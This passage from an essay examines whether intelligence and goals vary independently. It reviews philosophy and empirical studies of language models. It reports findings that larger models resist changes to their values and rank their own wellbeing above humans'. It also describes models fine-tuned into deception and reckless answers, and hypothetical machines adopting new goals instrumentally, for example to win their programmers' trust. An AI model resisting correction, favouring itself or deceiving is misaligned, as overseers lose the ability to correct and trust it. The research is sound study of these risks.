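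Such advice has much less authority than Kant wanted. Hubin accepts this, and says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. Stephen Finlay goes further in *Against All Reason*. He thinks that if reason contains even one norm that applies whatever people desire, we have no principled ground for rejecting others, and he suggests that it contains no instrumental norm either. On his account, each requirement to take a means to an end comes from a desire.

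Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, criticises Korsgaard from another direction. He shares her belief that people can choose for themselves what to do, but denies that choosing an end means endorsing it. This leaves room for something like what Aristotle called cleverness. An embezzler may think his plan is wicked and still carry it out with great skill.

If Korsgaard is right, a paperclip maximiser with no reason to make paperclips is not rationally required to buy steel wire. But it may still buy the wire very efficiently, and Bostrom's thesis concerns only the machine's skill. Korsgaard's argument would count against the thesis only if an agent that sees no reason for its end also loses its motivation, as a person may stop working hard after deciding that the job is pointless. That psychological claim is true of some people, but the argument gives no evidence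 that it is true of every possible machine.

Amelia's case is a better guide to how machines might examine their goals. She can judge one of her ends by how it affects the others. A machine with only one final goal has no other goal to judge it by, but a machine with many would often have instrumental reasons to give some of them up.

### Goals that stop making sense

Learning can also undermine a goal by showing that the goal rests on a mistake. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström examined four possible weaknesses in the theory that he later defended against Müller and Cannon. One comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who imagined a machine whose goal was to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. The machine might encourage kindness and churchgoing at first, until it learned enough about the brain to conclude that there are no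 souls.

Even this machine might keep its goal. If it cared about nothing else and still thought there was one chance in a trillion that souls exist, it would keep acting on that chance. A clearer example of a goal that intelligence rules out is writing down the largest prime number. Euclid proved that there isn't one, and a machine that understood the proof could not keep trying to write the number down, although it might switch to a related goal, such as finding a larger prime than anyone has found before. So high intelligence does exclude some goals. These exceptions resemble those that Bostrom and Armstrong had already made, and they do not affect the sand counter, because there is sand on Boracay to count.

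Learning makes many goals ambiguous rather than impossible. A machine from 1700 might want there to be as many fish as possible, at a time when many people counted whales as fish. If it later learned that whales are mammals, more closely related to cows than to cod, it would have to decide whether to keep protecting them. It could not determine from further facts about whales whether its goal concerned everything that swims in the sea or only one part of the animal kingdom. Omohundro (2008) expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, but this machine could clarify its goal in two ways that would lead it to want different things. Learning can therefore change what a machine pursues without giving it any moral insight.

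### An agent that rewrites its own goal

In an example from Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. If the paperclip maximiser refuses to adopt the same goal, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach. If it agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain. The paperclip maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

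Whether a machine gives in to a kidnapper's threat depends on how it makes decisions. It gives in if it compares what each action would cause (causal decision theory) or what each action would be evidence for (evidential decision theory). It seems that it would refuse under functional decision theory, in which it follows the general way of deciding that would work out best. A kidnapper who saw in the machine's code that it never yields to threats would gain nothing by threatening it.

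Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström described a case of the same kind in 2020, in which a machine needs its programmers' trust. In both cases, replacing the old goal serves that goal, so the machine adopts a new final goal by purely instrumental reasoning. Like their examples, the kidnapping counts only against the claim that a capable agent will keep its goal in every environment.

### Neither independent nor locked together

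In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jessica Taylor rejects both the view that intelligence and goals are independent and the view that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goals. If the axes of Bostrom's graph met at a slant instead of a right angle, increasing intelligence would also shift the goals somewhat. Taylor argues that agents do not in general divide neatly into a part that holds values and a part that holds beliefs. One of her reasons is that values depend on the concepts an agent uses, and learning changes those concepts, as it did for the fish machine.

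This is a more plausible picture of human beings than either extreme, and it may well be true of many machines. If Taylor is right, it is misleading to say that intelligence and goals vary freely, and there is much less reason to expect a machine's first goals to survive a great increase in its intelligence. But a tendency allows exceptions, so a brilliant sand counter could still exist, particularly if somebody designed it to keep its values separate from its beliefs. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also separates the claim that such a machine is possible from the claim that intelligence and goals vary freely.

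In a reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström describes the middle ground with an analogy based on a suggestion by Armstrong. A machine's goal is like a ball that rolls over a landscape as the machine learns and reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the ball can come to rest almost anywhere. If every intelligent agent discovers and obeys a single moral truth, the ball always ends up in the same valley. There might also be a limited number of valleys, or the ball might never stop. With several valleys, designers could not choose just any lasting goal for a machine, but they could try to start it on a slope that leads to a good one.

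Müller and Cannon seem to expect reflection to lead a machine towards ethics. Neither their argument nor Taylor's shows that it would. If reflection can make a machine lose interest in counting sand, it might also make a machine lose interest in looking after people. An engineer who had built a kind machine would then have to worry about reflection, which Müller and Cannon find reassuring in an unkind one.

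## Do ability and values vary independently in evolved and trained minds?

Intelligent agents might come to share values even if there are no moral truths to discover and none of them ever reflects on its goals. One argument for this starts from the fact that evolution shaped what animals know and what they want at the same time, and another from the advantages of cooperation. If either is right, some combinations of ability and goal will be rare. That would count against the forecast that clever machines will have strange goals, but it would not show that such machines are impossible.

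### Knowledge that serves needs

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* takes its account of animal values from Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution. An animal that could identify poisonous berries only by eating them would soon die, so natural selection favoured animals that spit out anything bitter. Campbell called mechanisms like this reflex vicarious selectors, because they reject a bad action before natural selection can eliminate the animal that takes it. The bitter taste works both as knowledge, because it predicts illness, and as a value, because it makes the animal spit. A bat's echolocation likewise picks out what matters to it, such as insects, obstacles and open space.

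The paper argues that every intelligent system needs something similar. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A machine that tried to score every possible course of action with a utility function would never finish. It has to ignore almost everything from the start, and on this account only values can determine what it ignores. A machine whose only goal was making paperclips could not list the things that might get in its way, such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds.

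Simon had made a similar calculation about chess but drew a different conclusion. His player ignores most moves because they don't seem to help him win. A paperclip maker could likewise ignore whatever doesn't seem to affect paperclips, and deal with rust when it found some. The argument therefore works against a perfect optimiser such as AIXI, which nobody can build. A machine that satisfices also needs a sense of what is relevant, but its goal and experience can supply that.

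Evolutionary history is also weaker evidence that intelligent minds converge on the same values than it first appears. Octopuses and chimpanzees are both good at solving problems, but most octopuses live alone, while chimpanzees care a great deal about their rank in a group. The values they do share, such as avoiding injury and finding food, come from natural selection and not from intelligence, since earthworms have them too.

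The paper's better argument is that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, because they learn both from human writing. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly not write "OK". The paper also puts at zero the probability that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would suggest using human flesh as a raw material. That is too confident, because further training can change such answers surprisingly fast. The paper also concedes that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours, for example by competing with people for electricity. Their values would then depend on what the selection process rewarded, however intelligent they were.

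### Cooperation while it pays

Suppose two traders meet repeatedly, and each can deliver good merchandise or cheat. If both are honest, each earns 3 per meeting. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns 5 that time, but the partner then cheats too, and each earns 1 from then on. If the probability of another meeting is always p, honesty is worth 3/(1 − p) in total and cheating is worth 5 + p/(1 − p):

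| Probability of another meeting | Honesty | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

A farsighted trader with no kindness will still be honest when p is 0.9. Greater intelligence usually brings greater foresight, so capable agents may cooperate more than foolish ones. But the same foresight leads the trader to cheat when p drops to 0.3, or when it learns to make the merchandise itself and no longer needs a partner. Sekatskaya's worry about a superintelligence that no longer needs people is an example.

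Even while cooperation lasts, the traders can want different things. One may be saving for his daughter's education and the other for an expedition to count sand. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that people in human societies do not share objectives either, and that a society holds together because it has ways of preventing and resolving conflicts. Its members maintain norms of behaviour by expressing approval and disapproval. These norms are often arbitrary, and the same pressure can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. People can therefore cooperate without coming to share the same values, and their cooperation does not guarantee that their shared norms are decent.

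Cooperation may change what agents value for its own sake. Many people leave a tip in a restaurant they will never visit again, and would feel guilty if they didn't. A plausible explanation is that people who cared about fairness made more reliable partners than people who recalculated their interests at every meeting. If so, humans converged on some cooperative values that now guide them even when following them brings no advantage. A machine that could easily calculate when honesty is to its advantage might never come to value honesty for its own sake. But it might pick up something like that value from human writing without going through the same history.

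### Goals that nobody typed in

Someone had to type in GPS's goal, and in what Russell calls the standard model, a designer writes the objective. A large language model has no separate utility function that an engineer could replace. Its developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, then train it further by rewarding answers that people prefer. Both stages adjust the same network, so it learns manners as well as grammar and chemistry. A user can still type a request, but how the model responds depends on its training.

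Researchers used to worry about how to make a cleaning robot throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, because the distinction was hard to write into a reward function. Language models have solved this problem. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, so a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. They think its failures look more like forgetting its assigned role. In such systems, knowledge of human norms does come with general ability, though a model could have this knowledge without being disposed to follow the norms.

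Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that experience of many environments should make large errors of this kind less likely. Researchers can test this by experiment, which they could not do when they wrote the goals themselves.

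### Preferences that grow more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, swapping their order. If a model chose at random, its preferences among any three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, like those of Omohundro's traveller who kept paying to change cities. In the largest models, preferences were circular less than 1% of the time.

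The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and assumed that a model picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a free umbrella has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the number is about 1.41 and the model should pick the parrot 92% of the time. The larger the model, the better this formula predicted its choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

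A model's preferences can be consistent without being good. Measured this way, GPT-4o's preferences implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is reassuring, but they were also less accepting of changes to their values, as Omohundro would have predicted.

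The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this happened because the models had trained on much of the same text, so the similarity may not show that greater ability itself makes values converge. Separating the two explanations would require comparing equally able models trained on very different material.

The consistency has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices reserved for testing. It is much less clear that these utilities govern what models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models agreed almost perfectly with one another about their values, far more than people do, but often did not behave as they had reported. It also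 cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect.

A single ranking may also misdescribe a model. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which people use a model changes its preferences, and says that Mazeika and colleagues treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. This treatment could hide a pattern, such as a model ranking outcomes one way as a tutor and another way as a salesman. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that large models answer such questions consistently, but only weak evidence that they have final goals.

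Researchers disagree about whether more capable models have better values. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that larger models generally come closer to desirable human values. *Value Portrait* (2025) found higher benevolence scores in two models trained to reason step by step than in other GPT models. But *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgments of 116 short moral scenarios with those of a representative sample of Americans, and found that each company's larger models differed more from the Americans than its smaller ones did.

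Both findings could be right. Most models favoured care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more strongly than the Americans did, so a model could move away from average opinion while moving towards what a reviewer considers desirable. Neither result isolates the effect of intelligence, because a company that works harder on its best model's abilities may also work harder on how it behaves.

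### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Changing a model's training is a better test than comparing finished models, because the starting point stays the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, and then asked it about unrelated matters.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarises an experiment in which a model trained on unsafe code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce it either. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the intentions the examples implied, not just from the code.

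The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein instead wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model they trained on secure code answered "end the friendship", while the same model trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

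They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both of two training runs for only two of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Training on reckless medical advice had a much stronger effect and misaligned all 12 models. When trained on code, the models had learned an average of 93% of the narrow task before the broad misbehaviour appeared, so stopping early usually gave them the skill without much of the change in character.

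Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their score is 0 if a behaviour is no more common than before and 1 if it has become universal. A behaviour that rises from 10% to 40% of answers, for example, scores (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.33. They also tested science knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow instructions. These are the average results for five of the models:

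| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in ability, in points | Change in coherent answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those versions hardly changed. The Llama model could therefore become much worse behaved or not, depending on the answers it was trained on, while doing about as well on the ability tests. This supports the claim that similar ability can go with different dispositions, at least in these systems. However, the drop in coherent answers calls for caution because it suggests that the harmful training also damaged the model in other ways.

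Gemma-4-31B is a cleaner case because its ability and coherence barely changed, while its score for deception was 0.425. The models already failed 46% to 70% of the deception tests before this training, so they were not honest to begin with. Qwen3.8-27B's tiny score is hard to interpret because the training method left much of the model's unusual design untouched.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its susceptibility, but Schreiber and Goldstein found a strong one. The largest model in the first study had 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which insecure code worked reliably in the second. The two studies also used different training data and tests. It is still unclear whether greater ability makes a model's values easier or harder to disturb.

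### Why bad traits come together

Nadaf investigated why training a model on one subject changes its behaviour on others. Nadaf had a model with 14 billion parameters process the same answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the difference inside the network. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random patterns would. When Nadaf blocked the shared pattern during harmful training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

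The model appears to have already had a general representation of a reckless character, which harmful training strengthened. But blocking that representation also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so the experiment did not cleanly separate the character from the habit. The model also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version. Insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

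*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work had implied. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers. After the researchers corrected for length, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

These experiments show that some values and habits come in clusters. A model that becomes reckless about medicine, for example, may become reckless about money too. This connection between traits does not mean that either follows from intelligence. Pushing the same model towards or away from the cluster changes its character much more than its test scores. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. Its reason is that they learn knowledge and values from the same text, but things learned together can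 still be separable afterwards.

Clustering might still limit which goals are easy to train. An engineer who wanted a model that was honest, gentle and devoted to writing insecure code might find that training the last trait weakened the other two. This would count against the strong version of the thesis, which says that a strange goal adds no special difficulty, but it would not show that every combination becomes impossible as intelligence grows.

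### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

Bostrom's sand counter has a goal and sticks to it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether the errors of language models look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like the blunders of someone who is merely muddled. They split error into a consistent part and a part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

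A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high has a bias of 2 and no variance. A scale that reads 2 kilograms too high half the time and 2 too low the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both have a mean squared error of 4. Incoherence is the variance divided by this error, so it is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. A machine that skilfully pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first scale.

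The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and generally collected at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. This was true even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent ones on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

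A model can be more incoherent than another even though its answers vary less. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has 2 and 8. Incoherence doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, while variance falls by four-fifths. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues found that bias fell faster than variance as networks grew.

The tasks also had correct answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had targeted those answers fairly well. They acknowledge that if developers trained a model on the wrong objective, consistent errors could make up most of its remaining mistakes as the others disappeared. Wiener's bottle factory would fail this way. The models they tested date from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

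These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model may choose consistently between two short descriptions and still act incoherently in a long task. They give a reason to doubt forecasts that treat any capable model as a single-minded maximiser. They are much weaker evidence against the orthogonality thesis, because the existence of incoherent agents does not rule out a coherent one with a strange goal.

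### Possible models and the models people build

Researchers could test this directly by training pairs of models at several levels of ability, one in each pair towards kindness and the other towards cruelty. If both remained equally able and kept their opposed values, that would support the possibility claim at each level tested. If the cruel models fell behind, or became kinder as their ability grew, that would be evidence that intelligence restricts goals. The fine-tuning experiments come closest to this, but they make fairly small changes to models that had already been trained on human writing.

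Forecasting what companies will build requires evidence about particular models and how their developers train and check them. Proving the possibility claim would not be enough. Even if cruel models were as easy to make as kind ones, developers who wanted kind ones might make very few cruel ones, though the insecure-code experiments suggest how they could make some by accident.

It also matters why a model is harmless. One model may be harmless because it has good values, and another only because it cannot yet do much damage. Making the second model more capable would make it safer if good values reliably came with intelligence, but otherwise would remove the only thing that kept it harmless.
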